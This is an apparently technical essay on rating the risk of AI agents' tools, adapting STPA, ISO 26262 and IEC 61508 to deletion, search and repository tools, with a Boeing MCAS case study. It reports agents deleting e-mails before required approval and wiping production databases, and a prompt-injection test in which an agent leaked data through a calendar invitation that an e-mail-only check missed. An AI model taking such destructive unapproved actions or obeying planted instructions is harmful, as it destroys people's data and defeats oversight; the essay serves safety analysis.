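Risk labels deal almost entirely with harm caused when the agent acts, but failing to act can also cause harm. This matters when choosing a safeguard, because a host that blocks deletions can cause the same harm as an agent that fails to make them. For actions with arguments, the *STPA Handbook* also recommends checking for too much, too little and the wrong direction. A deletion in the wrong direction would remove the current copy of a record and keep the outdated one. Duration applies only to actions that continue over time, not to a call that deletes one record and finishes.

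The handbook describes the four categories as provably complete, but somebody still has to think of the examples in each, and real incidents help with this. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the agent OpenClaw purged the e-mails of a safety director at Meta. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she believes it lost the instruction when it summarised its conversation history. This is an error of order, since the deletion came before the approval. The same paper notes that when an agent deletes files through a shell, the text interface to an operating system, a host can demand approval for the exact command but cannot infer from it which files the command will delete. The list for a shell tool therefore has to include effects, such as "deletes files outside the project folder", as well as commands.

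Each entry needs to include the context that makes the action unsafe. "The agent deletes records, causing data loss" is a poor entry because it gives the result without the context. "The agent deletes records while the filter matches customers who are not duplicates" describes something a designer can prevent. The context should be the actual situation, not the agent's belief about it. When Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a production database for a test one, the unsafe action was deleting from a live database. The mistaken belief was a cause, and analysts look for causes in a later step of STPA.

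One action can have many causes, so it makes sense to consider the action separately from its causes. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted the production database by running the `destroy` command of Terraform, a program that sets up and removes cloud infrastructure. It did so because Terraform's record of what existed was out of date. The automatic snapshots were deleted too, and according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the data was recovered a day later only because AWS support held another snapshot.

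The *STPA Handbook* keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails. This is stricter than ISO 26262, which gives some credit for dependable outside measures.

### A coding agent inside an AI laboratory

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that an AI laboratory uses internally. The paper models a generic laboratory from public documents, mainly those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumes that it already has monitoring, code review and sandboxes. It does not use older methods such as fault trees because those trace accidents to broken parts.

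*System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) looks for gaps in a plan for running a system. Laboratories publish no such plan, so the researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation, and found about 50 gaps. For example, the public documents describe access controls and lists of permitted commands, but not who keeps the underlying policies up to date. They name an officer who can approve temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody with equivalent power to reduce deployment. These are gaps in the public record, and laboratories may have people in these roles without saying so.

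The STPA identified eight hazards, including an agent with more permissions than its task needs and an agent that acts faster than its overseers can step in. For shell commands, it identified both running commands beyond the scope of the task and failing to run necessary ones. The researchers then used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios that could lead to unsafe actions, and another instance of the model to group them into 35 types. Several of these types would be useful for anyone rating tools to consider. In one, a stored credential keeps working after the permission has been withdrawn. In another, an operation is interrupted after it removes the old version of something but before it writes the new one.

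The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident although nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns:

- Controls loosen together over months, as exceptions to permissions accumulate and reviewers face more code.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
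- The agent's own code gradually becomes the standard for judging its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with the code, and confirm the explanation when they should be checking the code independently.

Any of these could make a tool's risk level out of date while the tool itself stays the same.

The researchers got further with public information than they had expected. They could build a plausible model of the laboratory and list hazards, but they could not establish whether controls are loosening or how strongly explanations sway reviewers. Relying on public information limited FRAM most, because it depends on observing how people actually work. The researchers also declined to rank the hazards. Estimates of severity and likelihood need incident histories and monitoring data, and they argue that numbers given without these would seem falsely precise.

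A company that rates its own agent is better placed, since it can look up the agent's permissions, logs and past incidents. Even so, different analysts would find different hazards in the same material, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. Methods for several agents working together are less developed. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for finding the causes of loss of control in AI systems, but these cover a simple control loop and not yet systems with multiple agents.

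### Starting from capabilities

An organisation with hundreds of agents may not have the staff to analyse each one from scratch. Khoo, Foo and Lee's *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2026) presents a quicker method from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The method, called the Agentic Risk & Capability framework, shares the abbreviation ARC with the TrustX scheme but works differently. It starts from what an agent can do, such as run code, manage files or make payments. Khoo, Foo and Lee prefer capabilities to tools because many tools do the same job, and one server can offer many different actions.

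Each capability maps to entries in a shared risk register. The version described in GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* has 46 entries, each backed by a real example or academic study. Every entry also has a failure mode: the agent errs, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. The team scores each relevant entry from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and applies controls to those whose scores reach the organisation's thresholds.

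One worked example is "Vibe Coder", an imaginary agent that builds web applications for people who cannot program. In a draft of the register, 48 risks applied to it, and 25 of those reached the thresholds. Khoo and colleagues score the deletion of database tables or files 3 for impact, because the application only ever reaches a staging environment, and 4 for likelihood, because Replit's agent had failed this way. The impact score depends on staging being separate from production, which it was not at PocketOS. An analyst working through the contexts of a deletion call would have been more likely to ask which databases the agent's credentials could reach.

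The thresholds could also exclude rare disasters. Vibe Coder's company sets both the impact and likelihood thresholds at 3. If the framework requires a risk to reach both, as it seems to, a catastrophic event with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would need no controls. A register organised by single capabilities is also weakest on combinations of capabilities, such as the reading and sending in the calendar leak. Khoo and colleagues list combinations among the risks that can remain after controls. The register is still a good source of candidate hazardous events, especially for a team without a safety engineer.

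### Why "reversible" is not one property

Reversibility can vary between actions of the same tool, but many rating schemes give each tool a single reversibility rating. Trofimov and Novikov, whose count of MCP hints showed that few tools are labelled destructive, also catalogued eight ways a task can leave the outside world in the wrong state even though the tools did what the agent asked.

| Anomaly | Example |
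|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice, gets no confirmation and pays again |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded and completes the order, but no money moved |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund for a payment that never happened |
| Residue | The agent calls off a trip but cannot get a refund for the flight |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before the approval, which then never comes |
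| Contaminated speculation | The agent sends invitations that name a room, and then gives up the room |
| Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same work |
| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an offer, but a supplier has already acted on it |

A payment that the company can get back is reversible in one sense, but the agent can still pay twice. In the flight example, an agent with €1,500 to spend saves time by booking a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously, and both bookings succeed, which puts it over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so labelling a general booking tool "reversible" would be right for the hotel and wrong for the flight. In the withdrawn offer example, the agent successfully withdraws the offer but cannot reverse the supplier's decision, and nobody could tell from a label on the offer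 tool whether the supplier had made one.

Trofimov and Novikov separate five properties of an action: whether it is safe to repeat, whether it can be undone, who controls when its effect becomes visible, whether it gives the same result each time, and whether its order relative to other actions matters. These properties vary independently. For example, additions to a counter give the same total in any order, but repeating one by mistake makes the total wrong. Deleting a particular record twice is harmless, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after another agent's update.

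Harm is harder to avoid when the agent can't tell whether a call succeeded. For example, a payment request may time out when the provider offers no way to check the result or repeat the request safely. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. If it carries on, the payment may be missing, and if it asks for a refund, there may be nothing to refund. If it abandons the task, an unwanted payment may remain, and if it waits, the task stays unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no program on the agent's side can solve this problem in general without help from the tool.

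The catalogue leaves out attacks, tools that their authors have described incorrectly, and planning errors such as booking a hotel in the wrong city. An analyst therefore needs to use it together with STPA's four prompts.

### A list for the deletion tool

The following list for the customer-service agent draws on the two methods and the incidents. Like NHTSA's analysis, it does not rely on planned safeguards, such as an approval prompt.

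| | Wrong action | Situation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletes a few customers who only look like duplicates | The database is live, and the last backup is a day old | The latest changes to those records |
| 2 | Deletes every record because the filter is empty | The database is live, and its backups are on the same volume | The whole customer database |
| 3 | Runs a clean-up meant for the test copy on the live database | The agent's account can delete in both | Live records that nobody meant to touch |
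| 4 | Deletes a duplicate before copying its notes | The notes exist nowhere else | The history of a customer's case |
| 5 | Repeats "delete the hundred oldest records" after a timeout | The first call had succeeded | A hundred more records |
| 6 | Leaves a record in place | The customer has asked for erasure, and the company has told her it is done | Her privacy and the company's reputation |
| 7 | Deletes an active customer, whom somebody later restores | Another system has already cancelled the customer's orders | Orders that restoring the record does not bring back |

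## Rating a tool by severity, exposure and controllability

Each of the seven entries on the deletion tool's list needs its own rating, because losing the whole customer database calls for more protection than losing a day's changes to a few records. ISO 26262's three factors can supply the ratings once they are adapted to agents' tools. No standard adapts them yet, and there does not seem to be any established scheme that gives agents' tools levels like ASILs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in power systems, vehicles, supercomputing and communication networks, describes graded certification of the kind used in aviation and car safety as a goal for the field.

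The nearest published scheme for tools comes from banking. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give each of an agent's tools a weight: 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads from outside, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. They add up the weights to get a total T, capped at 20, and combine it with scores for the agent's potential impact (I, from 1 to 10) and its autonomy (A, from 1 to 5):

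R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

An agent that scores 28.5 or more is in the top tier, and one that scores below 15.2 is in the bottom tier. The cap stops an agent with sixty harmless search tools from outranking one that can trade. But the formula also lowers the score for human approval, whether or not the approval works. An agent with an impact score of 9 and four irreversible tools scores 35 with full autonomy, but only 13.4, which is in the bottom tier, if a person has to approve every action. ISO's rule about planned safeguards would not allow this reduction.

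*ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, an undated web page, uses the car levels more directly but does not rate tools. It splits an ASIL D requirement between a machine-learning component and a rule-based check, each "ASIL B equivalent". Its arithmetic is unreliable because it multiplies two failure rates of 10⁻⁴, while its own table gives ASIL B a rate of 10⁻⁷.

The scales below are therefore an adaptation, and the letters they produce are not ISO 26262 ratings. A company can use the letters to compare hazardous events, but not to claim that it conforms to the standard.

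### Translating the three factors

On ISO's severity scale, anything short of an injury is S0. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses broader classes based on the military standard MIL-STD-882E. The top class includes death and significant loss of assets, and the classes below it distinguish errors that affect many people from errors that affect a few. The following table combines these classes with ISO's injury classes and MIL-STD-882E's dollar thresholds.

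| Class | Injury | Data | Money | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Nothing of value | Trivial | Nothing personal |
| S1 | Light or moderate | Work that staff can redo | Under $100,000 | A few people's data, with no lasting effect on them |
| S2 | Severe, survival probable | Records that the organisation needs and cannot fully recreate | $100,000 to $10 million | Sensitive data about many people, or lasting harm to a few |
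| S3 | Life-threatening or fatal | Records on which lives or the organisation's survival depend | Over $10 million | A disclosure that puts somebody's life in danger |

An event takes the highest class it reaches in any column. The dollar limits would suit a mid-sized or large company, but a loss of $1 million could bankrupt a firm of ten people, which should set its limits lower. The rater assumes that nobody notices the harm, stops it or restores anything. Backups count under controllability, so a rater who also lets them reduce severity counts them twice.

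Exposure is the share of the tool's working situations in which a wrong call would do harm. ISO's time bands work fairly well as shares of situations, so E4 is still anything above 10%. Car makers can look up many exposure values. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) mentions standard tables from the German Association of the Automotive Industry. A company with an agent has to sample past calls from its own logs and judge whether a wrong call at each of those moments would have done harm.

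The exposure rating depends on which wrong call the rater is assessing. Suppose the agent makes 95% of its deletions on a test copy and 5% on the live database. A badly written filter does serious damage only on the live database, so the exposure for that event is E3. But if the wrong call is running a clean-up on the live database that was meant for the test copy, the dangerous situation is that the agent's account works in both places. That is always true, so the exposure is E4. Moving more of the agent's work to the test copy would not change the E4 rating, but limiting the account to the test copy would remove the event.

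Controllability is how likely people are to notice a wrong tool call and undo it in time. ISO's percentages for drivers can be reused unchanged, so C1 requires people to succeed in at least 99% of cases. The rating takes into account an independent backup that already exists, but not a planned approval prompt.

C3 is a sensible starting point for an agent that runs unattended. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, controllability generally rises to C3 in vehicles that drive themselves for at least part of a journey, because the person in the car may be unable to take over. Lohn also expects automation to push some car systems to higher levels for this reason. An agent that clears out duplicates overnight also has nobody ready to take over. A company that claims C2 or C1 should have some evidence, such as a drill in which staff found and reversed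 errors that a colleague had planted.

The three class numbers then add up to a level as in ISO's table, from QM for 6 or less to D for 10.

### Four worked ratings

The table rates one hazardous event in each of four deployments. Three of them use the same deletion tool.

| Tool and deployment | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_records` on a test copy restored every night | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | QM |
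| `delete_records` on customer records that staff can restore within hours | S2 | E4 | C2 | 8 | B |
| `delete_records` on hospital medication records in live use | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| `search_files`, read-only, with personal data and outgoing mail in the same session | S2 | E4 | C3 | 9 | C |

If the agent deletes the wrong rows from the test copy, testers may have to repeat some work (S1). This could happen on any working day (E4), but the nightly restore brings the rows back automatically (C1). Ordinary good practice is enough, as long as the agent's account cannot reach the live database.

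The company needs its customer records and could not fully recreate them (S2), and nearly all of the agent's deletions here are on live data (E4). Staff will usually notice missing customers and restore them within hours, but they may not notice a handful missing among thousands until the backup has expired, so C2 is more realistic than C1. Choosing S1 because staff can restore the data would count the backup under both severity and controllability, and would lower the level to A. If the backups were on the same volume as the live data, as they were at PocketOS, one call could destroy both, making the event C3 and the level C.

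A deletion from the hospital's records is as reversible as one from the customer database, since both have backups, but a nurse may act on the record before anyone restores it. The record would look as if no doctor had prescribed the drug, so the patient could miss a vital dose or receive a second drug that is dangerous in combination with the first. The rating is higher because the harm is worse and can happen before the entry is restored.

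For the search tool, the hazardous event is that the agent finds the salary file and sends it to an outside address. The leak affects many people (S2), the agent can access the file in every session (E4), and nobody can undo the disclosure (C3). The resulting integrity level C applies to whatever stops personal data from leaving, which is probably a check on outgoing messages rather than on the search itself.

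"Outgoing mail" has to include every channel that can carry a message. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran a standard attack on an agent in a simulated office, planting instructions in text that the agent read. A defence that removed dangerous tools, including the e-mail tool, cut successful attacks from 40% of runs to none according to the test's own check, but that check looked only for e-mails. In one run, the agent had invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the stolen content in the invitation. Anyone who rates a search tool should therefore ask which of the other tools can reach an outside person.

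The static schemes put the four cases in a different order. One of them, from the agent-insurance paper *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), gives each type of action an irreversibility weight from 0 to 1.

| Case | Adapted level | MCP hint | Level 1–5 from Li and colleagues | Irreversibility weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | D | Destructive | 4 | 0.70 |
| Search with outgoing mail | C | Read-only | 3 | 0.00 |
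| Customer records | B | Destructive | 4 | 0.70 |
| Test copy | QM | Destructive | 4 | 0.70 |

All three static schemes rank every deletion above the search and give the deletions the same rating. The weight of 0.70 is for a deletion whose data can be restored, which is possible in all three places. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends that each deployment adjust the weights to its own backups and approvals, and a careful hospital would raise the figure. The zero for reading is harder to correct because it acts as a gate, so an action that changes nothing outside the agent cannot start an insurable loss.

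Owiredu-Ashley also gives read-only tools the lowest grade, but grades what the agent did rather than what its tools can do. The leak would therefore get a high grade when the e-mail went out. That works for analysing logs after a test, but someone who must decide beforehand whether search may run unattended needs a rating that takes the next step into account.

### The two defaults of create_repository

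The same scales can rate GitHub's `create_repository` tool under both of its defaults, public in version 1.3 and private in version 1.4. Suppose a company keeps nearly all its code private, and an agent creates a repository and uploads code to it.

| Wrong call | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the privacy argument when the code should be private | S2 + E4 + C3 = 9, level C | No harm |
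| Leaves out the privacy argument when the code should be public | No harm | S1 + E3 + C1 = 5, QM |
| Asks for a public repository when the code should be private | S2 + E4 + C3 = 9, level C | S2 + E4 + C3 = 9, level C |

The leaks are rated C3 for controllability because a stranger can copy the code before anybody notices. Wrongly making a repository private is trivial, since colleagues who cannot open it will complain and someone can make it public.

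The new default reduces the first event from level C to no harm, but the agent can still ask for a public repository by mistake, so the tool's worst event is level C under both versions. The change mainly makes the leak less likely, which the rating doesn't reflect because it leaves out how often the agent errs. The new default also simplifies the safeguard, because a host using version 1.4 has to hold only the calls that ask for a public repository, while a host using version 1.3 also has to catch calls that don't mention privacy.

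### Working out a SIL

The company cannot tell from a letter how much risk the safeguard has to remove. IEC 61508 handles this better because it separates the amount of risk reduction from the integrity of the function that provides it, while ISO 26262 merges the two, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out.

Suppose the customer-service agent makes 5,000 deletion calls a year, and one call in 10,000 would do serious harm if nothing stopped it. The company will tolerate 0.0025 harmful events a year, or one every 400 years.

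1. Without a safeguard, the agent makes 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 harmful calls a year.
2. The safeguard has to reduce this by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.0025 = 200.
3. It may therefore fail on at most one harmful call in 200, a probability of 0.005.
4. A reduction of between 100 and 1,000 times is SIL 2.

The per-demand scale is the right one here, since the safeguard has to stop a harmful call only about once every two years.

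The company can count its calls, but the rate of harmful calls and the tolerated frequency are much less certain. Khlaaf considers it hard to determine a tolerable risk for AI because nobody can quantify its failures the way engineers do for control equipment, and leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future research. The result depends heavily on the estimated rate of harmful calls. If the true rate is one in 50,000, the required reduction is a factor of 40, which corresponds to SIL 1. The tolerated frequency also has to be acceptable when added up across all tools. A company that allows 0.0025 serious events a year for each of 20 tools is accepting one every 20 years on average.

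Now suppose the company expands the agent's work and calls rise a hundredfold, to 500,000 a year. The agent then makes 50 harmful calls a year, which must be reduced by a factor of 20,000. That would be SIL 4 on the per-demand scale, but that scale no longer applies because the safeguard has to act more than once a year. On the hourly scale, 0.0025 events a year is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. *Design of Automatic Driving Safety Level and Positioning Accuracy* (2022) lists that band alongside ASIL B and C in a comparison table.

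So the level is still SIL 2, but the safeguard may now miss only one harmful call in 20,000 instead of one in 200. A safeguard that only just met the original target would now let a harmful call through every four years instead of every 400. The hourly scale suits equipment that breaks and stays broken until someone repairs it. A filter that misses an unusual request, or a person who approves the wrong one, may work properly on the next call, so the company should test against the figure of one in 20,000. A permission limit could plausibly meet that figure, but a person reading prompts is much less likely to.

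The letter from the earlier rating would not change either, because exposure is a share of situations, not a number of calls. This matters less for cars because a driver's mileage does not grow a hundredfold in a year. An agent's workload can grow that much in a month, so a company that relies on letters should still calculate the number of harmful calls whenever usage rises sharply.

### Objections to the transfer

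Exposure ratings assume that dangerous situations arise by chance, but an attacker can create them. Ordinary risk analysis multiplies the frequency of each possible event by its consequences and adds up the results. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider this impractical for systems built on language models, particularly when an adversary can adapt. Owiredu-Ashley's results show how little an average error rate would mean. Three of the four models tested never took a harmful action when their own behaviour was the only defence against the attack, while GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, did what the attacker wanted in 48% of runs. An agent that errs once in 10,000 ordinary calls could err half the time on a message written to mislead it, and the attacker can send the same message again.

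This objection is right about exposure and about the SIL calculation, and the method can answer only part of it. A rater can set exposure to E4 for any event that an attacker could cause, so that the level depends only on severity and controllability. Khlaaf treats a security threat as a kind of hazard, which supports keeping attacks on the same list as accidents. The resulting letter shows which attacks would do the most damage, but not how strong the defence has to be, because there is no stable rate of harmful calls to divide by. For these events, removing access makes more sense than calculating a SIL. Gutfraind and Bier collect more than 100 strategies that need no probabilities, including separating users from sensitive data and layering defences.

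Another objection is that the severity table treats unlike harms as equal. A leak of salaries and a severe injury can both be S2, and S3 puts a death in the same class as a loss of $10 million. Sharing a class means only that two harms deserve equally dependable protection, and the US military has long used a single scale for deaths and dollars on that basis. It doesn't mean the harms are equally bad, which many people would reasonably dispute. A more practical concern is that a company rating its own leaks has an interest in choosing a low class, since its customers bear most of the harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj require the head of the business line to assign an agent's impact score and the chief risk officer to countersign it, which at least prevents the development team from choosing its own score. Recording the table column with the class, as in "S2, privacy", also helps reviewers see what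 kind of harm the rater had in mind.

General-purpose agents are harder to assess because nobody can list all the situations they will work in. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about household robots. A conventional HARA starts from a fixed list of functions, but people can ask a robot for anything. In one example, a robot carries hot soup while a child plays nearby. An emergency stop would prevent a collision but could spill the soup on the child. An analyst who considered carrying and stopping separately would miss this hazard.

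Khlaaf argues that evaluating general models has become intractable because their operating conditions are undefined. In aviation, by comparison, regulators certify a particular aircraft design, never "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf proposes defining an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and assessing the risks within it. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed four fields and found that none had yet mapped its agents' limits this systematically.

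For tools that act on named targets, the problem looks manageable because the agent's permissions are limited, even if the user's requests are not. The customer-service agent can delete only what its account can reach. Chen and colleagues' own solution also suggests that the problem is manageable. Their program looks up the physical attributes of the things in an instruction, such as unpredictable movement for a child, and has a language model work out how up to three of them could interact. It expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazardous ones. A company could describe its data in a similar way, by whether it is live, whether staff can restore it, and whether other people act on it within minutes. These three yes-or-no attributes give eight combinations to rate, and every deletion falls into one of them. A browser or shell tool has no such limits unless a sandbox imposes them. Without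 a sandbox, the only defensible rating is that of the worst event the account could cause.

Statisticians would object to adding the classes, because the classes are ranks and the steps between them need not be equal. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes a statistical caveat about this problem in its scoring system for agents' security risks. Version 0.8 of the system came out in March 2026.

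In ISO's method, the sum is only a way to remember the table, and a committee can defend or change each cell. Some cells look odd when applied to an agent. A minor loss that could happen at any time and that nobody can prevent (S1 + E4 + C3) gets a B, and so does a possible death in fewer than 1% of situations (S3 + E2 + C3). A hospital might well decide that any S3 event needs at least a C. Nobody should calculate further with the letters, for example by averaging them across tools or treating D as twice as bad as B.

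More elaborate arithmetic can have the same problem. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) uses a language model to score an action in its context on many dimensions of risk, then converts the weighted average into a number from 0 to 100. Its sample thresholds automatically approve any action below 30. If an action scores the maximum on one of ten equally weighted dimensions and 0.1 out of 1 on the others, its average is 19, so it is approved. AURA separately measures how uneven the scores are. The result in this case, 54 out of 100, should prompt a review of the outlier, but a company that used only the thresholds would miss it.

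Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate a risk score by multiplying five factors, including frequency and severity, and dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. Their score for a simulated warehouse robot is 2,563,283, which they say is useful only for comparison because the inputs do not correspond to real losses. The divisor is more informative than the score because, like a risk reduction factor, it is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. It is about 1.5 for the robot, compared with the 200 that the deletion tool's safeguard needs.

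Finally, the method takes a lot of work. The deletion tool alone has seven events to rate, and many development teams have no safety engineer. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, found that participants lacked reliable ways to assess risks before choosing controls. It also found that a control that worked for one tool or environment could fail in another, which is a reason for teams to do the work rather than copy another team's safeguards.

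To reduce the effort, a team can give every S1 event a B without further analysis, since an S1 event cannot rise above B whatever its other ratings, and spend its time on S2 and S3. It can also rate tools as a group if they use the same account on the same data. Gutfraind and Bier consider general precautions such as access control adequate for simple systems that are used by trained staff and do not alter data. But a team that skips the analysis on those grounds should first check that the system cannot send data out, because without that check the search tool would also be exempt.

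### The two methods side by side

| | Static label | Severity, exposure and controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few lines of code, usually written once by the tool's author | A list of events and three judgements for each, which every deployment has to make for itself |
| Context | The same for every target and every combination of tools | Different for a test copy, a live database and a hospital |
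| Auditability | Anybody can read the label, but the reasons are rarely on record | A reviewer can dispute each judgement, but needs the company's logs and backup arrangements to do so |
| Typical error | The label does not fit the place where the agent uses the tool | An event is missing from the list, or somebody has argued a rating down |

A server's author can label a tool for thousands of customers at once, but the rating has to come from the organisation that knows which database is live. That is manageable for a company with a few dozen tools but not for a public registry with nearly 100,000, so static labels will remain the only information available when somebody first looks for a tool.

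Rating the whole agent takes less work than rating each tool, but it can't replace it because every call gets the same tier. Liu and colleagues' framework puts a typical tool-using agent in the top tier. The agent averages only 2.08 out of 3, but it gets the maximum score for both system reach and paths by which data can leave, because it calls outside services.

A false read-only hint affects every company that installs the tool, while a bad exposure rating affects only one. But outsiders can find the false hint by comparing it with the code, and one correction fixes it everywhere. People outside the company will probably never see the mistake in an exposure rating.

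This suggests using static labels to decide which tools to rate first, but trusting only the labels that raise a tool's priority. A company can move a tool labeled "destructive" to the front of the queue with little downside. A tool labeled "read-only" should stay in the queue until somebody has checked what data it can reach and whether another tool in the session can send that data out.

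## How reliable severity, exposure and controllability ratings are

The level B rating for the customer database depends on staff usually noticing missing records and restoring them in time. If staff are slower, controllability is C3 instead of C2, and the level should be C. The evidence on such rating mistakes comes from studies of engineers and language models, and from accidents in which a manufacturer had rated a danger too low. Controllability ratings look the least reliable of the three.

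### How far human raters agree

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified safety engineers had carried out in the car industry. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unrequested drive force or torque, but the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby vary. Two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. A senior engineer settled the rest.

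That figure probably overstates how well two separate teams would agree. The reviewers had trained on the same definitions and borderline examples, and they were checking ratings from earlier workshops, which makes agreement easier than rating from scratch. The 90% also covers written descriptions of the hazard, not just the ratings.

Two raters who agree on each factor 90% of the time can still rate many events differently. If their disagreements are unrelated, they will give the same three ratings to 73% of events (0.9³) and will match on all seven events on the deletion tool's list only about 11% of the time. Some of these differences would not change the risk level, because every total of 6 or less gives QM and two disagreements can cancel out in the total.

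Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that some disagreement is legitimate. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is correctly rated minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of somebody with dementia who may not respond to a warning. Siddique also expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees of the same system, but does not measure how far their ratings would differ.

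When two people rate a deletion tool differently, they should first check whether they had the same deployment in mind. For example, one may have assumed that the backups are on a separate volume, which they can look up. If they still disagree about how quickly staff would notice a missing record, they will learn more from a drill than from further discussion.

### Errors that come from the table

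Raters who agree perfectly can still get a misleading level. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox is the best-known critic of tables that turn rough classes into a level of risk. Cox's objection is that they can give the same level to very different risks, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Both problems occur with ISO's table. In the following example, either event could kill somebody:

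| | Event X | Event Y |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Situations in which a wrong call does harm | 12% (E4) | 9% (E3) |
| Errors that staff fail to undo in time | 12% (C3) | 100% (C3) |
| Level | D | C |
| Harmful outcomes per 1,000 wrong calls | 14 | 90 |

Event Y is about six times as likely as event X to end in harm but gets a lower level, because E4 covers anything from 10% to 100% of situations and C3 covers anything from 10% to 100% of errors. A third event, in which every situation is dangerous and nobody can undo the error, would lead to about 70 times as many harmful outcomes as event X but get the same level, D.

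Rough classes let a company make decisions without figures as precise as 12% and 9%, which it rarely has. If it did have them, it would not need the table. This is a good reason to use the classes to decide how strict a safeguard has to be, since an event rated C still gets serious protection. It is a weaker reason to use them to rank events when the company spends its budget from the top of the list, because then the order matters.

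Exposure ratings are often more reliable than severity and controllability ratings because a company can estimate exposure from the agent's logs. If the estimate is recorded next to the class, as in "E3, 9%", raters can see which ratings are close to a class boundary and choose the higher class for those.

### Boeing's MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose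 down again five seconds later.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. A major failure can reduce control or add to the crew's workload, but it ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined which safety requirements the supporting systems had to meet.

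Aviation's categories do not include a separate controllability rating, so Boeing's assumptions about the pilots went into the severity class. Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement;
- they would immediately act to reduce the extra force on the controls;
- they would need no exceptional skill or strength;
- they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor.

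Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On the ISO scale, an assumption about how people react can change a rating by two levels, from ASIL B to ASIL D.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but its engineers did not simulate the faults that could activate MCAS. In the accidents, a faulty angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS and also caused several other warnings. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, which the simulator test had not required.

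On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was already out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. In the flight data, the motor appears to be on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

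A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They countered several movements and switched the motor off. The problem returned when they switched it on again, so they flew on with the motor off and landed. The fault was therefore survivable, but NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. In the agency's announcement, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced. NTSB added that the report does not analyse the pilots' actions.

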